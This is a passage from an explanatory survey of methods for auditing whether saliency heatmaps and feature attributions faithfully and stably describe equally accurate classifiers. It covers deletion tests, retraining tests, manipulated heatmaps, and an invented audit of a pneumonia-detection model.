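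D'Amour and colleagues independently support this view. They found, without using heatmaps, that equally accurate networks behave differently on new kinds of data. But Watson and colleagues did not test what their own networks relied on. They inferred it from the explanations, which assumes the explanations are faithful. The support vector machine results don't settle the question either, because retraining probably gave nearly the same model each time and because a method can work well on smooth models but badly on neural networks.

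Both sides could be right about their own models, because they studied different pairs. Heo and colleagues started from a trained network and rewarded changes to its heatmap, so little in the training favored a change in how the network classified images. Watson and colleagues retrained their models, and nothing in retraining makes two networks rely on the same evidence.

### The crossed deletion test

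A deletion test removes pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them, starting with the highest scores, and records how the model's score falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall faster than when the pixels go in random order. Heo and colleagues summarised the fall with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

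Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ removal steps, and the result is averaged over all images. If a model's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their mean, the AOPC, is 0.45. A higher value means the heatmap highlighted pixels that the model's score depended on.

Testing each model with its own heatmap and with the other model's gives four curves for comparing the two models. Heo and colleagues did this for a DenseNet121 and an altered copy, using 10,000 validation images. The alteration had lowered the Grad-CAM scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest.

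Removing pixels in the order of the original heatmap produced almost identical curves for the two networks. The altered heatmap's order did much worse on both, even worse than a random order. Heo and colleagues conclude that the altered network still relied on much the same parts of the image and that its altered heatmap was wrong.

The below-random result makes sense if the network's reasoning hadn't changed. The search had pushed the important pixels down the ranking, so the deletion test removed them late, whereas a random order would have removed some of them early.

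This is good evidence for only one architecture, one explanation method and one kind of alteration. It doesn't show that the other altered networks kept their reasoning, including the ResNet50 that lost 3.1 points of accuracy. The two nearly identical curves would be stronger evidence with a further control that used heatmaps from an unrelated network. Most good classifiers need to see the object, so those heatmaps might predict DenseNet121's behaviour quite well too. An average over 10,000 images can also hide a minority on which the two networks rely on different evidence.

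Other pairs of models could produce different patterns:

| Which heatmap lowers model A's score faster? | Which heatmap lowers model B's score faster? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A's | B's | The models rely on different evidence, and each heatmap reflects its own model |
| A's | A's, while B's does no better than random | The models rely on similar evidence, and B's heatmap is misleading |
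| No clear difference, both beat random | No clear difference, both beat random | Both heatmaps find useful evidence, or the test is too coarse to separate them |
| Neither beats random | Neither beats random | The method fails on both models, or the removal itself disrupts them |
| B's | A's | Check for mislabelled files, then distrust both heatmaps |

The fire-engine models produce the first pattern. Removing the red paint affects only model A, and removing the ladder affects only model B.

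An auditor should compare the two heatmaps within each model, rather than compare one model's curve with the other's. Suppose model A has an AOPC of 0.40 with its own heatmap, 0.20 with B's and 0.15 in random order, while model B has an AOPC of 0.55 with its own heatmap, 0.65 with A's and 0.50 in random order. A's heatmap is the better guide to both models because it gives a higher AOPC than B's in each. Comparing 0.55 with 0.40 would wrongly favor B's heatmap, because B's confidence falls quickly whatever one removes.

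In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan P (2026) compared crop-disease classifiers trained on one central collection of images with classifiers trained by federated learning, in which several farms train on their own images and a server averages the weights. Grad-CAM had better deletion scores on the federated classifiers, but they warn that those classifiers may simply have been more sensitive to missing pixels. They therefore use deletion only to compare explanation methods within a single model.

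### The objection about unrealistic inputs

A photograph with a third of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. The problem is worse when comparing two models, because models that agree on realistic images can still differ on unrealistic ones.

This objection weakens some outcomes more than others. If two models respond differently to half-deleted images, the auditor can't be sure that they would rely on different evidence in ordinary photographs. But when Heo and colleagues used the original heatmap, both networks responded in nearly the same way. The objection weakens their conclusion less, because the networks could have responded differently to these strange images and didn't.

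The way pixels are removed or filled in can also change which method looks better. For the centrally trained classifier in *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced with an average colour, but worse when the test started from a blurred image and restored the highest-ranked pixels. So a conclusion is not secure if it holds with only one kind of replacement.

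However, avoiding unrealistic inputs altogether can hide differences between models. The fire-engine models give the same output on every photograph in the collection, so distinguishing them requires an image of a red vehicle without a ladder, or of a vehicle with a ladder that isn't red.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model is trained on incomplete images, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Many popular explanation methods did no better than random on this test.

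This reply fails when the question is what an existing model relies on. Suppose model A's heatmap correctly highlights red paint. A model retrained without the colour can learn to use the ladder and be just as accurate. The correct heatmap would then count as useless under ROAR, because ROAR measures whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, not what model A used.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem with negative scores. Suppose wheels are strong evidence for "truck" and count against "fire engine", although both vehicles have them. ROAR removes the wheels from truck pictures, where they score highly, but leaves them in fire-engine pictures, where their score is negative. If fire engines made up 40% of the pictures with visible wheels before the removal, they make up all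 of them afterwards. The retrained model can then recognise fire engines by their wheels, and its high accuracy gives the heatmap a poor ROAR result.

Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores fixes this but not the problem of redundant cues. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so a good heatmap should preserve accuracy. They also propose retraining only the final layer to stay closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes about a hundredth of the computation.

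When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in three small image-classification tasks, all three methods they tested did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept only the top 10%, Integrated Gradients consistently came first. They take this as a sign that their tests work, because theory had led them to expect that result. This reasoning is partly circular, because the tests can't independently confirm a method if they trust the tests for agreeing with that method's theory. On SwinT, a larger transformer network, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random, which they attribute to weaknesses in the method.

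Even their lighter version doesn't settle the fire-engine case. Model A's earlier layers may detect ladders even though its final layer ignores them. Retraining the final layer on images with only the ladder left could make it start using the ladder, and B's heatmap would then look correct for A as well.

### AXE, a test that uses only real data

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* takes another approach with its AXE score. For each input, AXE finds other real inputs with similar values for the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the original input. The score is the share of correct predictions. Because AXE never creates artificial inputs, a developer can't influence it by changing how the model treats unrealistic data.

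The researchers tested AXE on ten manipulated models, built from three datasets on lending and criminal justice. The models based their predictions on race or gender alone but made LIME or SHAP highlight a harmless feature, the foil. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with a single feature, and checked which one ranked higher on each quality score.

| Quality score | What it measures | Wrong preferences out of 10 |
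|---|---|---|
| PGI | How much the output changes when one alters the most important features | 3 |
| PGU | How much the output changes when one alters the least important features | 7 |
| AXE | How well the most important features predict the output on real data | 0 |

PGI works much like a deletion test, and its mistakes show that the objection about unrealistic inputs matters in practice. For one lending model that based its decisions on gender, altering gender changed the output by only 0.032 on average, while altering the foil changed it by 0.148, so PGI favored the wrong explanation. AXE gave the explanation that named gender a perfect score of 1.00 and the one that named the foil 0.68.

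This was an easy test for AXE, however. Each model used only one feature for real inputs, so that feature almost had to predict the output well. A model that combines ten features would be harder to judge. AXE would also be hard to apply to photographs, since comparing a few pixels would rarely be enough to find other photographs that get the same output.

AXE can't distinguish the fire-engine models either. Red paint and the ladder each predict both models' outputs perfectly, so both explanations score 1 for both models. The paper requires explanations to differ when the models' internal mechanisms differ, and also to ignore how models behave away from real data. Those requirements conflict here because the two mechanisms produce different outputs only on inputs outside the data. AXE can detect an explanation that names an irrelevant feature, but it can't show which of two features a model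 uses when both carry the same information.

### Why stability is not enough

An explanation method that ignored the model and always highlighted the centre of the photograph would pass every stability test. The weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues can detect such a method, because the method's heatmaps stay the same when random numbers replace the network's weights. The test usually starts with the weights nearest the output and works back towards the input.

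*FedXCrop*, from November 2026, includes this test for a MobileNetV2 network that identifies crop diseases with 99% accuracy. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, for 40 images of apple leaves.

| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
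| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's heatmaps hardly changed when the classification layer, which turns visual features into a diagnosis, was randomized. Saini and Manikandan P conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. Its heatmaps still depend partly on the network, since their correlation with the original heatmaps fell sharply once earlier blocks were randomized too.

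SmoothGrad heatmaps from the federated and central classifiers had correlations of 0.61 to 0.67. This is little evidence of shared reasoning, because heatmaps from a trained network and a copy with a random classification layer had a correlation of 0.75. The Grad-CAM correlations between trained classifiers are more informative, since they were 0.74 to 0.76, well above the 0.39 after randomisation. The comparison is rough, as the figures for trained classifiers come from 380 images of many crops.

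A method can pass the randomisation test and still be untrustworthy, as Heo and colleagues showed with Grad-CAM. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found that Grad-CAM passed the test on two chest X-ray networks. After they reset the classification layer, the new heatmaps' average correlations with the originals were 0.03 and −0.13.

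Yet the heatmaps hardly helped to identify wrong diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct from incorrect findings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 at the hospital that supplied the training data, while the networks' confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. This shows that a heatmap can depend on the model and look anatomically sensible without helping a doctor decide whether to believe the diagnosis. The heatmaps could still have been faithful, since a network can make a mistake while using the right part of the body.

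### The impossibility theorem

Some explanation methods also have a mathematical limit that applies even when two models receive the same heatmap. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who wants to know how a model would respond to a change in one feature near a particular input, such as whether the output would rise if a loan applicant's income increased slightly.

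Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, so that by completeness the score is $f(1) - f(0)$. Near $x = 1$, one model is flat, with $f(x) = 1$, and another rises, with $f(x) = x$. Both output 1 at $x = 1$. These formulas hold only near $x = 1$, so either function can have any value at 0. The score is 0 if $f(0) = 1$ and 1 if $f(0) = 0$, so either model can have either score.

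Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works with many features, provided that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and the type of model is flexible enough. Ordinary neural networks usually meet these conditions. For any rule that uses only the feature's score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

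In the example, sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a flat one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than guessing "rising" 90% of the time.

The theorem shows that two models can behave identically near an input and receive different scores, or behave differently and receive the same score. Comparing their heatmaps therefore isn't enough to tell whether their local behaviour differs.

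In the one-feature example, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0. The mistake is to use that score to predict the effect of a small change near 1. The plain gradient can predict that effect if the change is small enough, because it is 0 for the flat model and 1 for the rising one.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. They checked whether the scores could predict the direction of a feature's effect, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

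The image result has limited relevance to heatmaps because the experiment changed one pixel at a time. People usually use a heatmap to find an important region, and a method could do that well while failing to predict the effect of changing a single pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A regulator who wants to know whether race affects income predictions can change the recorded race for many people, leave everything else the same and count how many predictions change. Running this test on two models compares their use of race without a heatmap. The altered records must be realistic, though, or the test faces the same objection as deletion. It can also miss discrimination through a related feature, such as a person's neighbourhood.

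## Carrying out an audit and reporting it

An auditor first has to decide what the heatmaps are for, because a heatmap method can pass an audit for one purpose and fail for another. A hospital that retrains its own classifier every month wants heatmaps that stay similar from one version to the next, while a regulator wants heatmaps that a dishonest developer can't manipulate.

### The procedure

1. Fix the purpose and the required degree of equality. The purpose determines the explanation method's settings, the similarity measure, the score at which a heatmap counts as fooled, and whether the models need equal accuracy or equal probabilities. Writing all this down before computing any heatmaps rules out picking the most flattering result afterwards. Elangovan and Ting call this "benchmark gaming" when someone reports only the explanation method that makes a model look stable.

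2. Build a pool of equally accurate models. The auditor retrains the model with new initial weights, a new data order and new dropout choices, and discards every copy whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance, overall or for any group that matters. This rules out a large gap in accuracy as the reason for different heatmaps. Two copies that are each within 1 point of the submitted model can be 2 points apart, so the tolerance around that model should be half the largest acceptable gap.

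3. Measure rerun variation on every model. This rules out blaming the models for the explanation method's own sampling noise.

4. Compare heatmaps across seeds, then across architectures. High similarity across seeds makes it unlikely that the explanation depends on luck in training. The seeds come first because a difference between two architectures means little if two runs of one architecture differ just as much.

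5. Run a worst-case search, or commission one. Each explanation method needs several searches, since any single one may fail by bad luck. It also needs a control network that gets the same extra training without any reward for changing its heatmaps. A successful search rules out using a clean heatmap as proof that a model ignores something. A failed search rules out very little, because a better one might succeed.

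6. Keep only the images that all the models label the same way, and report how many remain. This step has to wait for the altered models, because their predictions count too. It rules out a different label as the reason for a different heatmap.

7. Apply the crossed deletion test to the models and their heatmaps. This can make it unlikely that two heatmaps differ because the models rely on different evidence.

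8. Report distributions and worst cases as well as averages. This rules out a good average that hides a few completely changed heatmaps.

### How many models the pool needs

Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks for each setting. To check whether fewer would have been enough, they repeatedly drew random pools of different sizes from their results and calculated the share of near-best networks in each pool. The standard deviation of this share across pools had a median of 0.097 with 10 networks, 0.074 with 20, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. If the true share is 60%, a pool of ten could easily give 50% or 70%.

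Small pools had another problem besides random error. With ten networks, the estimate typically differed from the full pool's by 0.143. A likely reason is that a small pool often lacks the best network, so its other networks look closer to the best than they are.

These figures don't settle how many models a heatmap comparison needs, and Apicella and colleagues point out that even 100 may not be enough for other measures. Heatmap overlap is an average over pairs of models, so its error behaves differently. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, and one unusual model can lower all 19. The overlap between models $i$ and $j$ can be written as

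$$o_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average overlap, $u_i$ is the effect of model $i$ on all its pairs, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of these two effects, the average over all pairs of $n$ models has the variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

If all the variation comes from the models, treating the 190 pairs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, and adding more images doesn't correct this.

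The auditor should therefore resample models as well as images. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which provides retrained copies of the language model BERT, describes a suitable procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap. This procedure draws separate random samples of training seeds and test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result could vary. When comparing two things, such as two explanation methods, the auditor uses the same draws for both. A draw will usually contain some models more than once. When calculating heatmap overlap, the auditor must leave out pairs made of a model and its own duplicate, since their overlap would be close to 1.

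The number of runs also matters when the auditor wants to show that two architectures are equally accurate in general, rather than that two finished models are. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between training runs, $\sigma^2$, from the variation due to the choice of test items, $v$. With $n$ runs of each architecture, each on its own test sample, the difference between the two averages has the variance

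$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + v_A}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + v_B}{n}$$

Suppose that, for both architectures, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, and the choice of test images contributes a separate standard deviation of 0.6 points. With two runs per architecture, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.0 point. Unlimited test images would lower it only to 0.8, whereas twelve runs per architecture would lower it to 0.4.

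Knopov and Shvai revisited a published comparison of two training methods with two runs of each. The average AUROC scores were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01 failed. They calculated that the test had only about a 3% chance of passing with two runs per method. An 80% chance would require about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. They suggest running a small pilot to estimate the variation between runs, then planning with a cautiously high estimate of that variation, because the pilot's own figure often leads to too few runs.

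### An invented audit

The company and numbers in this example are invented. A company wants approval for a ResNet that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it gives the auditor its training data and code. The auditor trains nine more ResNets and ten DenseNets, for a total of 20 models including the submitted one. An equivalence test on 5,000 labelled X-rays shows that each new model's accuracy is within 1.5 percentage points of the submitted model's. Heatmaps take longer to compute than predictions, so the auditor computes them for only 500 of these X-rays.

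The audit covers two explanation methods. Coarse returns a 14 by 14 grid, while Fine scores every pixel and uses random sampling. The auditor averages Fine's scores onto the same grid, then measures overlap as the fraction of the 20 highest-scored cells that two heatmaps share. With 196 cells, two random heatmaps would have an overlap of about 0.10. A heatmap counts as fooled if its overlap with the submitted network's heatmap is below 0.3.

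The auditor also runs five worst-case searches for each method, and all ten altered networks stay within the accuracy tolerance. The 20 models and the altered networks all assign the same label to 400 of the 500 X-rays, and the results come from those 400.

| Measurement | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap, two runs on one model | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average overlap, two seeds of one architecture (90 pairs) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
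| Least similar of those 90 pairs | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Average overlap, two architectures (100 pairs) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Average overlap, two models and two different patients | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fooled after ordinary retraining | 1% | 6% |
| Fooled after the same extra training without a search | 0% | 2% |
| Fooled after a search, average of five | 85% | 22% |
| Fooled after the most successful search | 88% | 31% |

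Coarse is much more stable under retraining than Fine, but much easier to fool. The difference in stability is too large to be chance. When the auditor resamples both models and X-rays, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.25 between the methods is 0.20 to 0.30, and the interval for Fine's average of 0.55 is 0.50 to 0.60. Resampling only the X-rays would have given an interval of 0.54 to 0.56 for Fine's average, which is far too narrow. The overlap of the least similar pair has no such interval, but training more models could lower it but not raise it.

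The auditor then runs the crossed deletion test. The figures are the average fall in a network's score, so higher is better.

| Network under test | Method | Its own heatmap | The other network's heatmap | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ResNet, paired with another seed | Coarse | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A ResNet, paired with another seed | Fine | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| An altered network, paired with the submitted one | Coarse | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
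| An altered network, paired with the submitted one | Fine | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Fine's heatmap of a retrained ResNet is a better guide to that network than Fine's heatmap of another copy. The copies therefore seem to rely on partly different evidence, and some of Fine's instability seems to reflect that real difference. Coarse doesn't pick up the difference, which may be one reason it looks so stable. After a search against Coarse, the altered network's own heatmap is a worse guide to it than random order, but the submitted network's heatmap is still a useful guide to it. The altered network probably still uses the same evidence, and its heatmap is misleading.

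Whether a method passes depends on what the user needs from it. A hospital that trusts the company and wants explanations to look familiar after each monthly update should choose Coarse, but Coarse may not show when an update has changed the evidence the network relies on. A developer who wants to detect such changes should choose Fine and average several runs to reduce the noise.

A regulator may suspect that the network uses a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray to recognise which hospital it came from. Coarse can't rule this out, since the best search changed 88% of its heatmaps. Fine is better, but 31% of its heatmaps changed, which is still high, and a stronger search might change more. The regulator should cover the marker in many X-rays and count how many diagnoses change.

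### What the auditor's access allows

The auditor in the invented case had the training data and code, which many auditors don't have. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

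Auditing is hardest when the company supplies the explanations as well as the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers auditors who collect many decisions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent with one another. The number of queries needed can be impractically large, particularly when the inputs have many dimensions, and it depends largely on how small a region each explanation covers. If an explanation applies to one applicant in a million, the auditor has to query about a million random applicants to find one other person it covers, and the data can't contradict the explanation before then.

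An auditor who has the weights of one finished model can compute the heatmaps independently, measure how much they vary between reruns, and run deletion tests. With some labelled images, the auditor can also start a worst-case search from that model. The search shows whether someone could manipulate the model's heatmaps, but not whether the developer already has.

An auditor who has the training data and code can check whether the submitted model is unusual. Suppose the auditor trains 19 copies and finds that the submitted model's heatmaps give race a lower score than those of any copy. If the developer trained the model in the same way and submitted it without looking at the heatmaps, this has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. The result is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. The check can also catch a developer who trained 50 models and, without altering anything,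 submitted the one with the lowest score for race. That model's score for race would be lower than those of all 19 copies about 72% of the time (50/69). The check fails if the developer hands over a different training recipe from the one they used.

An auditor who has the original model can compare predictions and heatmaps directly and run the crossed deletion test. But a developer could present some other network as the original. Good records make this harder, because the auditor can use them to repeat the training and check that it produces the supposed original. Apicella and colleagues recommend saving the random state for initial weights, data order and dropout separately, along with details of the software and hardware.

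### Audit frameworks published in 2026

Several frameworks from 2026 could guide an audit, but the ones closest to a checklist keep the model fixed. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using these explanations should report, including the output being explained, the baseline, the random seeds, at least one sanity check, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. The stability measures they name all apply to a single trained model. The sanity check changes the model, but the changed model no longer classifies correctly. A useful eleventh item would be the number of retrained models, their accuracies, and how similar their heatmaps are.

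Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine two measurements into a Trust Score. Robustness is high if an explanation barely changes when they add noise to the input. For fidelity, they replace the $k$ highest-scored features with average values, which gives a new input $x_{-k}$, and calculate

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{-k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

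Under this formula, a fidelity near 1 means that removing these features barely changes the prediction, but they interpret it as a sign of a noticeable change. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the features clearly mattered, yet fidelity is only 0.33. If it falls only to 0.88, fidelity is 0.98.

This mistake changes which method scores higher in their results. For a neural network that predicts malnutrition in regions of Madagascar, LIME received a Trust Score of 0.81 and SHAP 0.73. Reversing the fidelity part gives 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance, and here it also made the error harder to notice.

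The framework from Owotogbe and colleagues covers the robustness of whole AI systems rather than heatmaps. It contains 44 requirements, and 128 practitioners rated 43 of them; 81% of the ratings were favourable. Some of the requirements also suit heatmap audits. Auditors should state their claim, scope and acceptance criterion, explain how limited access restricts their conclusion, and repeat the assessment when the model changes. But nobody has tested how well the requirements work in a real audit.

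Other proposals do vary the model. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) adapt a software engineering technique that tests programs whose correct output is unknown by checking relations that should hold between outputs. They define five relations between how models behave and which features their explanations highlight, and try them with SHAP and LIME on two tabular datasets. One aim is to help people select an accurate model with trustworthy explanations.

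Woźnica and colleagues provide open-source software, ARSA ML, that measures how much near-optimal models from automatic training packages differ. The AXE test in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* favours explanations that distinguish between equally accurate models, which is almost the opposite of a stability test's aim.

Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the explanation method, and anyone who claims general stability to test more than one method. The models in their own experiment were not equally accurate. The networks had an AUROC of about 0.97 before fine-tuning and at least 0.99 afterwards.

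| Framework | Is the model fixed? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey | Yes, except in the sanity check | The input or the method's random samples |
| Ralinirina and colleagues | Yes, within each score | The input |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Usually, with reassessment after updates | Inputs and operating conditions |
| Elangovan and Ting | No | Fine-tuning, architecture and explanation method |
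| Spieker and colleagues | No | The choice among near-optimal models |
| Woźnica and colleagues | No | The choice among near-optimal models |

### Averaging over an ensemble

When equally accurate models have different explanations, the auditor has to decide what to tell the people who rely on the models. One option is to average the outputs of several models in an ensemble and explain the ensemble. For linear explanation methods such as SHAP, this gives the same scores as averaging the models' separate explanations.

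Ley and colleagues tested this by drawing ensembles at random from the 1,000 networks they had trained on each of five financial datasets. They measured how often two ensembles had the same five most important features for a person, with the same signs. The improved ensembles in the table also start from four trained networks but add many variants that take little compute to produce. Some variants are made by adding a little noise to a network's weights, and others lie on a path between two networks along which the loss stays low. The explanation method is SmoothGrad.

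| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Improved ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home loans) | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |

Larger ensembles gave more consistent explanations. For input gradients on Give Me Some Credit, the median person's chance of keeping the same five features rose from 50% with single networks to 95% with ordinary ensembles of up to 20. On HELOC, ordinary ensembles needed 12 networks to raise that chance from 0% to about 40%, while the improved method needed two.

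Ensembles may help less with images. When Watson and colleagues combined three X-ray networks, the consistency of the explanations hardly changed. Ley and colleagues varied only the initial weights, without dropout or data shuffling, so ordinary retraining could produce more disagreement than they measured.

An ensemble's explanation only describes the ensemble. If a bank uses one network to decide on loans, averaging its explanation with those of 19 others doesn't explain why that network rejected an applicant. For the averaged explanation to apply, the bank would have to make its decisions with the ensemble and pay to run all 20 networks. The average may also match none of the models if their explanations form separate clusters. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the average with each feature's standard deviation across models, or the share of models that rank the feature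 in their top $k$.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting only the statements that hold for every model within the error tolerance. They illustrate this with five networks trained on artificial data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, matter equally. For one input, the average SHAP scores ranked $x_2$ first (4.65), followed by $x_1$ (3.90) and $x_3$ (2.23), but one network, which had the second-lowest error, ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. Laberge and colleagues therefore leave these two features unranked and report only that both matter more than $x_3$. They drop a fourth feature because the sign of its score differed between networks.

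The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. It orders the remaining pairs the same way as a ranking by average score or average rank would.

For some types of model, Laberge and colleagues can check a huge number of models without training each one. With random forests, they train 1,000 decision trees and consider every forest that contains at least $m$ of them. A forest's SHAP score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores, so the lowest possible score is the average of the $m$ lowest. If five trees have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, any forest of at least three trees has a score between 2 and 5.67, so the feature's score is positive in every such forest. The same method can compare two features, using the difference between their scores.

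On the Adult Income data, Laberge and colleagues considered all forests with at least 798 of the 1,000 trees. These forests have an error rate of at most 17%, about 3 percentage points above the best. The partial orders kept 54% of the statements that could be made from a single model's explanations. For one woman whom the forests wrongly gave a low chance of a high income, every forest assigned gender a score close to zero. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. That goes too far, because all the forests come from the same 1,000 trees, which were trained in the ordinary way. The data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, which can reveal gender even if a forest doesn't use the gender feature.

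They also trained models to imitate COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants, and asked why a 22-year-old Black man had a higher risk score than a 54-year-old white man. In the best-fitting model, race had a positive attribution. Among models whose loss was within 2% of the lowest, some gave race a negative attribution, but all gave age the largest. This shows that the data allow an explanation without race, but not that COMPAS ignores race. The imitations used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137 factors.

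Models that agree can still be wrong. In a house-price example, all the good models attributed one house's high price mainly to the quality of its materials and finish. They predicted prices between \$350,000 and \$415,000, but the house sold for \$466,000.

One model that disagrees is enough to block a statement, even if 999 others agree with it. Requiring only a majority, however, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Requiring unanimity prevents such circles. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult, because a looser one admits more models and leaves fewer statements. Laberge and colleagues plot this trade-off and choose a point by eye.

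The method doesn't yet cover all the good neural networks for a task, because there are too many to search. An auditor could apply the rule to a pool of 20 trained networks, but a statement that holds for all 20 might not hold for the next one. For photographs, ranking a few named regions, such as the left lung and the corner marker, would make more sense than ranking thousands of pixels. The auditor also has to decide whether to include altered networks from a worst-case search in the pool, which could leave no ranking. A regulator who suspects manipulation still needs to include them, but a hospital that trusts its developer can reasonably leave them out.
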